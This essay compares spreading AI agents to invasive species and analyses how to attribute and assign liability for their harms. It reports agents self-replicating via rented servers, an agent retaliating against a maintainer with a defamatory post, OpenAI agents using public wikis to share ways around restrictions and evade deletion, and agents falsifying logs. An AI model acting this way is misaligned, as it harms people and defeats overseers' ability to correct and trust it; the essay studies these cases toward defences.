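None of these arguments requires an AI that can do everything a person can. In the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026, Ulrich imagines three kinds of software lineage without general intelligence. Lamarck consists of programming agents that modify themselves, Remora of companion chatbots that seek resources, and Mycelium of trading bots that operate through legally registered companies. These are scenarios to explore, not forecasts. Remora is the hardest to classify as domesticated or feral, because people would choose to keep such a chatbot, but perhaps out of an attachment that didn't benefit them.

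An essay from March 2026, *Personality self-replicators*, describes a more specific mechanism, in which an agent copies the text files that define its personality but not the model it runs on. For an agent on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, these files take up only about 50 kilobytes, while a large model's own file may be a terabyte. At 10 megabits a second, the model would take more than nine days to upload and the personality files a fraction of a second. To copy itself, an agent would rent a server, install OpenClaw, transfer its files and start the program. The copy could keep using a commercial model over the internet, so nobody would have to steal one.

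These files meet the conditions for selection unusually well. On Moltbook, they shaped agents' behaviour far more than other agents' posts did, and an agent with permission can edit its own file. According to the essay, the personalities best at spreading would become more common, within limits set by the model they run on. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, with fraud, spam and wasted computing power but no threat to civilisation.

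Some critics of this assessment think that most self-copying agents would earn money legally, since trade is a much larger part of the economy than crime, and that people would welcome them. Others think the essay underrates how hard they would be to stop, because an agent that can switch suppliers or fall back on a downloadable model does not depend on any one company. The second objection has become stronger as downloadable models have improved. But whichever model it uses, the agent still has to pay for computing power or steal it, and both leave traces.

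### What has happened outside the laboratory

People already select among deployed models and prompts in the ordinary course of business. Some ingredients of selection by survival alone also exist. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers, but they acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Selection requires many generations in which some variants outlast others, not just a single act of copying.

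The closest thing to a trial in the open world is *OpenLife* (2026), which released six language-model agents that had to earn their running costs. The researchers gave the agents no tasks, but they created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes the agents requested. Six agents are also too few for much selection. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents survive and reproduce without this human help, but in a simulated world.

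Nobody has documented a population of agents in the wild that changed over generations because some variants were better at avoiding removal. Such a change would be easy to miss, though, since few operators record where an agent's prompt or memory came from. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents record the lineage of prompts, memories, tools and modified models. They would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own. Lineage records would at least let an operator see whether one variant was spreading and how fast, and look for the reason before that variant made up half the population.

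## What invasive species management teaches

Land managers have spent more than a century trying to clear unwanted plants and animals from fields, islands and lakes, and some recorded how often they succeeded and what it cost. Nobody has yet had to clear a spreading population of AI agents off the internet, so the land managers' experience is the closest thing to evidence about how that might go, provided that agents resemble species in the ways that affect removal.

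### Four stages and a curve

An alien species is one that people have carried outside its natural range, on purpose or by accident. Biologists usually divide an invasion into four stages: introduction, when the species arrives; establishment, when it forms a population that sustains itself; spread; and impact, when it does harm. *Invasion strategies in round goby (Neogobius melanostomus)* notes that each stage has its own chance of failure. A garden plant may die in its first winter, survive for decades in one valley, or spread across a continent without doing harm. The stages are hard to tell apart in the field because a population often stays small for a long time before it grows quickly.

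In *Curbing the major and growing threats from invasive alien species is urgent*, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2024) summarise a global assessment they wrote for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity. At least 37,000 alien species have established themselves somewhere in the world, and there is evidence that more than 3,500 of them do harm. The yearly cost passed $423 billion in 2019, which Roy and colleagues consider a very conservative estimate. It had quadrupled every decade since 1970, though better record-keeping may explain part of the rise.

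Managers often draw an "invasion curve", which plots the area a species occupies over time. It starts low, climbs steeply and levels off once the species has filled the suitable habitat. As IPBES explains, eradication becomes less likely and more expensive as the species spreads. Managers therefore try first to keep a species out, then to eradicate it while it occupies only a few sites, then to contain it. If these fail, they pay indefinitely to limit the damage.

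### How many newcomers become pests

According to the "tens rule", which became popular in the 1990s, about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those become pests, which is about 1% of all introduced species. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, combined 102 tests of this idea and found no support for it. On average, about 25% of alien plants and invertebrates and about 50% of alien vertebrates passed from each stage to the next. At those rates, roughly 6% of introduced plants and invertebrates and 25% of introduced vertebrates would become pests.

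The 3,500 invasive species in the IPBES totals are about 9% of the 37,000 established alien species, close to the tens rule's 10%, but they include only species with documented harm. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), from the American climate research centre NE CASC, describes a study of more than 12,000 plant species in hundreds of places. On average, about 20% of established alien plants became invasive, with rates from 7% on some mainlands to 33% on tropical islands.

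The share of introduced species that establish themselves also depends on when one counts. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, studied 7,866 ornamental plants that gardeners had brought to Hawaii since 1840. Only 5% had established themselves in the wild, compared with 31% of the 815 species introduced more than 80 years earlier. The older species may also have differed in other ways, such as how widely people planted them, but a species that has not spread in its first twenty years may still become a weed.

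There is no comparable percentage for AI agents, and using a figure from plants would be a mistake. But the warning about time also applies to agents. If few of them caused trouble in the first year or two after a release, that would be weak evidence about how many eventually will.

### The number of attempts

Propagule pressure is the number of individuals of a species introduced to a place and how often they are introduced. It matters because an event that is unlikely on any one occasion becomes likely after enough occasions. If each of n introductions succeeds with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

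1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, this is 9.5% after 100 introductions, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000.

Independence means that we learn nothing about one introduction from the failure of another. Introductions are often not independent, because the same cold winter can kill every newcomer. Suppose instead that conditions are hopeless for every introduction nine times out of ten, and that otherwise each has a 0.01 chance of success. The average chance is still 0.001, but the results are very different.

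| Introductions | Chance of at least one success, independent | Chance of at least one success, shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 10% |

Copies of one AI model that all face the same defences are closer to the right-hand column. Most of the time they would all fail, but if the defences had a weakness the model could exploit, 5,000 attempts would produce about 50 successes at once. Each new model or newly discovered security flaw also changes the conditions. If each change brought an independent 10% chance of such a weakness, the chance of at least one after ten changes would be about 65%.

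*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies and found that larger introductions were more likely to establish a population. In the 11 experiments that supplied raw data, releasing ten times as many individuals multiplied the odds of success by about 11, enough to raise a 10% chance to 55%. Increasing the number released from 10 to 100 mattered most. Very small groups often die out by chance, and some also suffer from the Allee effect, in which individuals survive or reproduce less well when there are few of them.

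Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, argue that the number of birds released does not consistently predict whether an introduction succeeds. In historical records of 832 releases, groups of 2 to 10 birds succeeded 28% of the time and groups of 11 to 100 succeeded 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. They also point out that people often kept releasing game birds where a population already existed, so the recorded totals exaggerate how many birds were needed to establish one. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the numbers, so Cassey and colleagues' result is the better guide to whether numbers matter. The bird records still show that factors other than numbers matter, and so does the muskrat invasion described in *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*. Five muskrats escaped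 from a farm near Prague in 1905, and within three decades the species had overrun Europe.

If a company releases many agents that together have 5,000 independent opportunities to escape, the formula implies that the chance of escape at each opportunity must be about one in 100,000 to keep the chance of any escape below 5%. Testers would need roughly 300,000 trials without an escape to be confident that the chance per opportunity is that low.

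### What eradication costs

The best-known figures on removal come from California. In a chapter of *Turning the Tide*, edited by Veitch and Clout (2002), Rejmánek and Pitcairn compared 53 infestations of 18 weeds that state officials tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000. Officials declared success only after finding no plants for three years in a row. The costs below use the chapter's rough figure of $96 per hour of work, including travel, equipment and herbicide.

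| Area of infestation | Eradicated | Still under way | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 hectares | 13 | 2 | $6,000 |
| 0.1 to 1 hectare | 3 | 4 | $17,000 |
| 1 to 100 hectares | 5 | 9 | $144,000 |
| 100 to 1,000 hectares | 3 | 10 | $177,000 |
| Over 1,000 hectares | 0 | 4 | – |

The four largest projects had already cost an average of about $4.1 million each. In each of the three successes above 100 hectares, the plants grew so thinly that officials had to treat less than one hectare.

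In *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012) examined 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases, 49% of which succeeded. They tested whether success depended on the size of the infestation, the speed of the response, how much the authorities knew beforehand, or whether the campaign was on an island. Only size had a clear effect. Campaigns at a single site succeeded most often, and 32% of national campaigns succeeded.

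The finding about speed doesn't necessarily contradict the usual advice to respond quickly. The authorities began 74% of the campaigns within a year, which left few slow responses for comparison. A quick response may also help mainly by catching an infestation while it is small, and the analysis already controlled for size.

Small size doesn't guarantee success, however. In *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand*, Howell (2012) reviewed 111 government programmes and found that only four had cleared every known site. Each of the four covered less than a hectare in total, but so did many that had not succeeded. Misjudging how far the weed had spread was a major problem in the programmes that officials abandoned.

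These results are poor compared with those in the IPBES assessment, which counted 1,550 eradication attempts, 88% of them successful. Most of those successes involved mammals and other vertebrates on islands, where managers can reach every animal and the sea keeps others from returning. Roy and colleagues report that success is very rare for species widespread on continents, and that eradication at sea is almost impossible. An exception came in 1999, when Australian officials found Caribbean black-striped mussels in a bay in Darwin, probably within six months of their arrival. They quarantined the bay, treated the water with bleach and copper sulphate, and eliminated the mussels.

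Two large campaigns against weeds show how widely costs can vary. In Australia, kochia had spread over 3,277 hectares, and managers cleared it from 98% of affected properties in eight years. The work took 15,536 hours, or about $1.5 million at the Californian rate. In North and South Carolina, a campaign against the parasitic plant witchweed lasted 45 years and cost more than $250 million. It reduced the affected area from 2 million hectares to 2,800. The campaign was a great success as containment, but it still had not eradicated the plant.

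### Cures that became pests

Species introduced to control pests sometimes become pests themselves. In the 1930s an Australian brought about 100 cane toads home from Hawaii and released them to eat insects that were ruining crops. The toads are poisonous, and by the 1970s native animals were dying at an alarming rate after contact with them. Lucchesi reports in *Detective Dogs, Toads, and Artificial Intelligence Can Help Control Invasive Species* that volunteer hunts have at times reduced toad numbers by 27% to 48% but have not stopped the invasion. Similarly, people released about 105 cattle egrets in Hawaii in 1959 to control insects, and the egrets now eat the chicks of endangered birds and pose a hazard to aircraft.

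Such disasters are unusual among species released to control weeds. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* found that about 8% of these species affected other plants and about 1% did so seriously. Roy and colleagues report that biological control worked in more than 60% of 347 programmes against plants and invertebrates. The safest choice is usually a species that eats little besides its target, unlike the cane toad, which eats almost anything it can swallow.

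Companies may similarly want to release agents that hunt down other agents. An agent that can only suspend accounts at one cloud company resembles the specialised insect, because its mistakes stay within that company and people can reverse them. An agent that could copy itself and break into other people's computers would have the same abilities that made its targets dangerous.

### The stages for an AI agent

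The four stages translate fairly easily to an agent that runs without anyone's permission, and different organisations could detect it at each one.

| Stage | What happens | Who might notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Someone releases the agent, or it gets out of a test | Model provider, operator | Test it beforehand, limit its permissions, cancel its login details |
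| Establishment | It finds computing power and a way to pay for it | Cloud hosts, payment firms | Check new customers, close accounts, freeze funds |
| Spread | It starts copies elsewhere | Model providers, cloud hosts | Look for accounts that behave alike, warn one another |
| Impact | It sends spam, commits fraud or overloads servers | Website owners, banks, victims | Block it, limit its requests, report it |

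Website owners are likely to notice last and can do the least. An owner who blocks an agent protects only that site, much as a farmer who pulls up weeds protects one field, and the agent carries on elsewhere. If the agent uses a commercial model, the model's provider is much better placed to notice and stop it, because every step the agent takes passes through the provider's computers. If the agent runs on a downloaded model, stopping it depends mainly on the cloud host and the payment firm.

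Hosts would struggle to detect a small population by its size. Fifty cheap agents would need only about one chip and cost about $165 a day, so their bill would look like a small company's. A host would have to look for other signs, such as several new accounts that run the same software and pay from the same source.

No single organisation sees the whole population of agents, and New Zealand's abandoned programmes suggest that this matters a lot. A cloud company that deleted the twenty agents it found might think it had finished, while another two hundred were running on its competitors' servers. It would do better to share its findings and arrange for every host to act at the same time. The companies would need to agree on this in advance, since competitors are unlikely to negotiate during an emergency.

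### How agents differ from weeds

AI agents are in some ways easier to stop than invasive plants. An agent stops when nobody pays for its computing power, unless it can steal some, whereas a plant gets its sunlight free. Many agents also depend on a company that can cut them off. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, pointed out in 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion never copied their model out of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore have stopped them by shutting down those computers.

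An agent's files, however, can survive without payment. Like seeds in soil, they may sit in a backup or a forgotten account until someone or something restarts them. California officials waited three years before declaring a weed gone, but there is no obvious waiting period for declaring an agent gone.

People introduce most agents on purpose because they are useful. People also introduced some invasive species on purpose, including ornamental plants in Hawaii and cane toads in Australia. But usefulness makes prevention harder, because a cloud company that turned away every unfamiliar agent would lose customers, whereas a border official can turn away a crate of snakes with little downside.

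Distance slows the spread of a species but not of AI agents. The muskrats advanced at a steady speed, so the area they occupied grew in proportion to time squared, and in twenty years they would cover four times as much ground as in ten. People could also set traps along the edge of their range. Agents can start copies on another continent as easily as in the next room, so their numbers could keep doubling until they ran out of money or machines. If ten agents doubled in number every day, defenders who took ten days to respond would face about 10,000. The Californian practice of surveying a site, treating it and returning some months later would be far too slow, so much of the response would have to be automatic.

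Agents may also react to countermeasures. Weeds can evolve resistance to a herbicide over generations, but an agent that reads about a new detection method might change its behaviour the same day.

Clout and Veitch list five conditions for eradicating any population: proper planning, a commitment to finish, methods that put every member at risk, removal that outpaces reproduction, and a way to prevent re-invasion. Companies could meet the first two if they chose to, and probably the next two for agents on a single provider's model, because the provider can cut off every account it recognises. Agents on downloaded models are harder to reach, since some hosts will be slow or unwilling to help. Preventing re-invasion looks impossible as long as anyone can download a capable model and start again. Defenders might therefore eradicate a particular population of agents, but they should expect to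 manage the problem permanently, as email companies do with spam.

### Ball's new species

Ball goes further and argues that agents beyond anyone's control are inevitable. He calls them "self-sovereign", a term from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song and her co-authors for agents that decide what to do, pay for their own computing, move between hosts and adapt to new conditions. He expects them to work in large groups, perhaps with different models cooperating across dozens of cloud companies. The best comparison he can find is a new species entering an ecosystem, in this case the entire digital world.

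He expects this for several reasons. Some of the necessary abilities also make agents useful to businesses, so developers will keep improving them. No one can make every developer in the world build well-behaved agents, even if some learn how. People, some of them wealthy, have also told him that they intend to release such agents deliberately.

These are good reasons to expect introductions, but weaker reasons to expect establishment. Ball regards the cost of computing as the one built-in limit on how far agents can multiply. He expects competition to push their pay for odd jobs down to subsistence level, which would make crime attractive, and he says it is "deeply unclear" how many agents could support themselves. His argument therefore supports the claim that some free-living agents will exist better than the claim that there will be very many.

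Ball opposes a complete ban because he thinks agents that could not earn money lawfully would turn to crime, much as prohibition made the drug trade worse. He would instead give each agent a permanent identifier, let lawful agents trade, and freeze the assets of those that commit crimes. Agents with no person responsible for them would face extra restrictions on buying houses or operating machinery. He also considers blacklisting every self-sovereign agent that runs on a badly behaved model. This might give agents that help build new models a reason to make those models behave well. In ecological terms, the aim is to let agents survive by being useful but not by being parasites. These measures depend on reliable identification, which does not yet exist.

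His comparison with drugs is weaker for deliberate release. A ban on releasing agents would not stop every attempt, but it could reduce the number, and propagule pressure suggests this would matter. Suppose each release has a one in a thousand chance of founding a lasting population. With 5,000 releases a year, the average wait for the first success is about ten weeks. With 100 a year, it is ten years, though it would be shorter if better models raised the chance of success in the meantime.

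## Why harm from many agents is hard to attribute

Ball's plan to freeze the assets of criminal agents works only if someone can identify which agent committed the crime. Attribution means establishing which agent, and which person behind it, caused a harm. Four obstacles can prevent attribution.

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator is unknown | An agent spreads lies from an account that names nobody |
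| No single act was necessary | A server fails under far more requests than it took to bring it down |
| Each act was harmless alone | Two agents each publish half of a dangerous instruction |
| The records are too many or too unreliable to read | Investigators have a thousand long logs, and agents have altered some of them |

A register of operators would reveal who ran the agent that spread lies, but it would not show whose request brought down the server.

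### When no agent made the difference

Suppose a server fails if it receives 60 or more requests in a second, and 100 agents, each with a different operator, send it one request each in the same second. Courts usually start with the "but for" test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If any one of these agents had sent nothing, the server would still have received 99 requests and failed. Every operator can therefore truthfully say that their agent made no difference, although the server would not have failed if 41 of the agents had sent nothing.

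The test gives odd results near the threshold. If exactly 60 agents had sent requests, all 60 would count as causes because each was necessary, but if one more had joined them, none of the 61 would count, because any 60 would have been enough.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a broader test, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some group of acts that was enough to produce the harm. If a hundred agents act and any 60 of them are just enough to produce the harm, each agent forms such a group with 59 others, so all hundred are causes.

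Some legal authorities treat each person who contributes to a harm as a cause, even when fewer people would have been enough. In a 2021 case about insurance for Covid closures, the UK Supreme Court imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough, and thought it right to treat each of them as a cause. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, has a similar example of three people leaning on a parked car. But people pushing a bus towards a cliff can see what they are doing, whereas an operator whose agent sends one ordinary request has usually done nothing careless. A court could therefore find that the agent helped cause the failure and still not order the operator to pay damages.

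### Dividing the harm

If the operators do have to pay, someone must decide how much each owes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a general method in 1953. Imagine that the participants arrive one at a time in a random order, and charge each with the extra harm that its arrival produces. A participant's share is the average of that charge over all possible orders:

share of i = average of [v(P and i) − v(P)],

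where P is the group that arrived before participant i, and v is the harm a group would do by itself.

In the server example, the 60th agent to arrive does all the harm. Each of the 100 agents is equally likely to be 60th, so each gets 1% of the blame. If the failure cost $10,000, each operator would owe $100.

Shapley proved that only his method of dividing harm among participants meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole harm, interchangeable participants get equal shares, a participant that never adds harm gets no share, and a participant's share of two separate harms combined is the sum of its shares of each.

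The results are less obvious when participants differ. Suppose one operator sends 41 of the 100 requests and 59 others send one each.

| Method | Operator with 41 requests | Each of the other 59 |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" test | The only cause | Not a cause |
| Shapley division among operators | 68% | 0.5% |
| Division by number of requests | 41% | 1% |

The large operator's Shapley share exceeds its share of requests because it brings down the server whenever at least 19 of the others have arrived first, which happens in 41 of its 60 possible positions. It could lower its Shapley share to 41% by sending its requests from 41 accounts that looked unrelated, because a court would then treat them as separate participants. A fair division therefore depends on knowing which agents belong to the same operator.

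Shapley division can also be unfair because it measures contribution and ignores fault. If 99 operators had permission to use the server and the hundredth used it after being asked to stay away, each would still owe 1%. The method also ignores the actual order of events, so an operator whose agent sent its request after a warning that the server was nearly full would owe no more than one whose agent sent its request before the warning.

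The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. The server's owner could have limited requests. If the owner's failure to do so counts as another necessary contribution, the owner's share is about 41% and each agent's falls to about 0.6%. Whether to include the owner is a legal or moral question rather than a mathematical one. The method also requires an estimate of the harm that every smaller group would have done. This is easy for a server with a known capacity but close to guesswork for a rumour or a market crash.

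### Harmless pieces

When two agents each supply half of a dangerous instruction, causation is simple. The harm required both halves, so each agent is a "but for" cause, and Shapley division attributes 50% of the harm to each. Fault is harder to establish, because negligence generally requires harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and perhaps neither operator had reason to foresee it.

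Attackers can disguise harmful work by dividing it into tasks that each look innocent, as they did in an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025. If one person planned the division, that person is clearly to blame, though someone still has to find them. If the pieces come from agents with unrelated operators, there may be no planner to find. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

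### The attack on a software maintainer

Two cases from 2026 show how investigators tried to identify the people behind agents. The first involves Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a graph-drawing program with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires every new contribution to involve a person who shows that they understand the code. In February, an agent operating under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change, and Shambaugh closed the request.

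The agent responded by researching Shambaugh and publishing a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept proposing changes to other projects. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, according to a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

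Nobody could tell who was running the agent. It used OpenClaw, which people can install on their own computers without registering. The best evidence was its public activity record on GitHub. A reader named Robert Lehmann showed Shambaugh how to extract the times of the agent's actions from that record. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that a program was acting by itself, but the timing could not show whether somebody had told it to retaliate.

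Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh, the operator described the agent as a social experiment and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They usually sent the agent replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent did.

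Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had posed as an agent. He could not be more certain because nobody could verify the operator's account and the one independent log covered only GitHub. He found some clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them, and the public never learned the operator's name. The public got a plausible account within a week only because the operator volunteered one.

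Timing tests like Shambaugh's also have limits when researchers use them on whole populations. Ning Li (2026) examined posts and comments by 55,932 Moltbook agents over 14 days. OpenClaw wakes an agent at fixed intervals, so an agent acting alone should post fairly regularly. Li classed 15.3% of active agents as autonomous because their timing was regular, 54.8% as influenced by people because their timing was very irregular, and the remaining 30% as unclear. But an agent acting alone may also post irregularly if it replies to other people's messages, and an operator who wanted to look uninvolved could send instructions on a timer.

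### The German programming wiki

DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit, had received only about 20 edits in the decade before agents began posting there on 24 May 2026. A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began removing them. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies whose names began with ZZZ (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

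The agents were apparently supposed to look up answers on the web within a time limit, without posting anything. The wiki's old software let visitors edit pages just by opening a specially written web address, so permission to read the site was enough to edit it. The agents used the site to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

The moderator could see the posts but could not easily tell where they came from. In late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, went looking for unauthorised agents. They asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of site could be changed by opening a link, and its suggestions led them to old wikis. They published their report on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter covered the discovery for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*,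 which put the number of agent edits at over 15,000.

Several clues pointed to OpenAI. About half of the agents gave themselves names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and their questions resembled tests set by AI companies. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, adds that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Visitors from OpenAI's own network who browsed like people first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day.

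These clues are not equally strong. Anyone can rent machines from Azure or sign a post with OpenAI's name, and the agents had even discussed impersonating the site's moderators, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The visits just before the editing stopped are harder to explain unless the agents were OpenAI's. Even so, attributing the agents to OpenAI was an inference until the company acknowledged the episode on 5 September.

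The public learned who was responsible 94 days after the moderator first noticed the posts, but OpenAI knew earlier. Reuters' sources said that officials had known for weeks, and the June visits suggest that some staff had known for longer. Riley reports that the company had treated the episode as a research matter rather than a security incident.

Investigators then traced similar activity elsewhere by matching usernames, text and obscure questions, such as one about cancer in Iowa. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, report that one group counted 18 further sites and another counted 23, though Reuters could not verify every claim. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many agents took part, because the 3,700 names on the posts may not represent 3,700 separate agents.

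Blame was easy to divide in this case. Each edit added only a little to the moderator's work, but if deleting one took five seconds, deleting 15,000 would take about 21 hours. One company ran all the agents, so it would be responsible for all of that work however anyone divided it. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki, said that responsibility lay with the people and organisations behind the agents, and that OpenAI had not contacted him.

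### What each remedy can do

| Remedy | Obstacle it helps with | Cost to privacy | Who can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and registries | Unknown operators | Sites could track an operator's agents, and a leak could expose their owners | People who use false identities or pass their agents off as human |
| Activity logs | Unreliable records, and harmless pieces if investigators can combine logs | High, since logs contain users' messages and files | People who run downloaded models, or switch between providers |
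| Strict liability | Harmless pieces, since victims need not prove fault | Low, though operators may keep more records | Operators who are anonymous, abroad or penniless |
| Shared liability | Acts that were not individually necessary | Low | The same operators, whose share falls on the rest |
| Compulsory insurance | Operators who cannot pay | Insurers may demand to see logs | Anyone who runs agents uninsured |
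| Compensation fund | All four, for the victim | Low, though a levy requires some metering | Users of stolen or unmetered computers |

### Identifiers

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, and investigators could use it to find whom to contact after an incident. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most worthwhile when a system could have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting real people.

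A registry could keep operators' names private, just as anyone can see a car's number plate but only certain authorities can match it to an address. To prevent tracking, an agent could show each website a different number that only the registry could connect to its operator. That would protect people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a dissident who uses an agent to publish, as long as the registry was secure and honestly run.

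No scheme for identifying agents would stop a determined person from running a downloaded model without an identifier. Websites could turn away agents without one, but they would then have to tell these agents from human visitors. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other safeguards depend on.

Identifiers would have been of limited help to the wiki, because the agents were not supposed to post at all and OpenAI would have had no reason to prepare them to identify themselves there. But Microsoft presumably knew which customer was renting the Azure machines. If moderators had had a fast way to report abuse to Microsoft, and Microsoft had passed the reports on to the customer without revealing its name, that might have stopped the edits in early June.

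### Logs

An activity log records what an agent read, which tools it used and what it did. If the log also includes the agent's instructions, it can help show whether the operator told the agent to do something. A full log from MJ Rathbun's operator would probably have settled most of the questions that Shambaugh could answer only with odds.

Logs soon become too large for people to read. A million agents, each making 300 requests an hour (the rate assumed earlier for a cheap agent), would produce 7.2 billion log entries a day. Investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had about 1,300 very long transcripts, and METR (2026) says they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Redwood Research found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

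The software around the model can protect logs from falsification by sending each entry to a computer that the agent cannot reach and by adding a code calculated from the previous entry, which makes later changes obvious. Searching billions of accurate entries is harder, especially when a harm combines the actions of several operators' agents and each operator holds only part of the record. Pooling everyone's logs would help find such combinations, but it would also create an enormous store of private messages. A reasonable compromise would be for each company to keep its own logs for a limited time and disclose the relevant parts under a court order.

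Good logs are also of little use to victims who don't know the logs exist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that companies should not be free to decide whether to disclose such events. On 16 September OpenAI announced voluntary deadlines for disclosure. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company will publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving third parties, which include many of the cases outsiders most need to know about, will take longer.

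### Liability, insurance and funds

Strict liability makes someone pay for a harm whether or not they were careless. It would help a victim when two agents' work is harmless separately but harmful in combination, because the victim could not prove that either operator should have foreseen the result. But it would also make operators liable for combinations they could not prevent, which could discourage useful agents. The case for strict liability is strongest where an operator chose to let an agent act unsupervised in a risky setting, as MJ Rathbun's operator did.

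Liability can be shared in two main ways. If each operator owes only their own share, and 40 of the 100 operators in the server example are untraceable, the owner recovers $6,000 of the $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full sum from any operator who is found, and that operator can then seek contributions from the others. The 60 known operators would each pay about $167 instead of $100. This protects the victim, but it makes identifiable operators pay for harm caused by the agents of people who hid.

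A court could also hold developers liable. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. A similar rule would be practical for AI because most widely used agents run on three families of models. But it would be harder to justify, since the drug itself was harmful, while a model's effects depend heavily on what operators do with it.

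Insurance would help victims of operators who could not afford to pay, and insurers might charge less for agents with good logs and spending limits. But agents that tend to fail together are hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss in a year. It expects to pay $100,000 a year, and if the agents fail independently, it will almost never pay more than $200,000 in a year. If they all fail together, it will pay nothing in most years and $10 million about once a century. An insurer might therefore refuse to cover too many agents running on the same model, which would give operators a reason to use different ones.

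A compensation fund can pay victims even when nobody identifies the operator. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau uses money from motor insurers to compensate people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. For AI, a 1% levy on the cost of running a million cheap agents would raise about $12 million a year. Victims would still have to show that an agent had harmed them. The main drawback is that a careless operator would pay no more than a careful one, so a fund works best as a supplement to liability.

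### What American, European and British law provides

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI agents, so most claims fall under state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. MJ Rathbun's operator could not have used that defence in California, but a claimant would still have had to prove the other parts of a defamation claim. American courts let people sue an unnamed defendant and then seek account records that might identify the defendant. Federal law generally protects websites from liability for what others post, so a lawsuit against GitHub would probably have failed. Many states have also limited joint and several liability, so victims may be unable to recover an untraceable operator's share of the damages from other defendants.

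The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not reputational damage or a business's lost sales. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which left most claims against operators to national law.

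The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but many ordinary agents fall outside that class. Reporting rules also have gaps. OpenAI had signed an EU code with deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) notes that those deadlines did not cover events like the wiki incident. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Fortune (2026) reported that the New York legislator Alex Bores asked after the wiki incident whether it proved the need for mandatory requirements.

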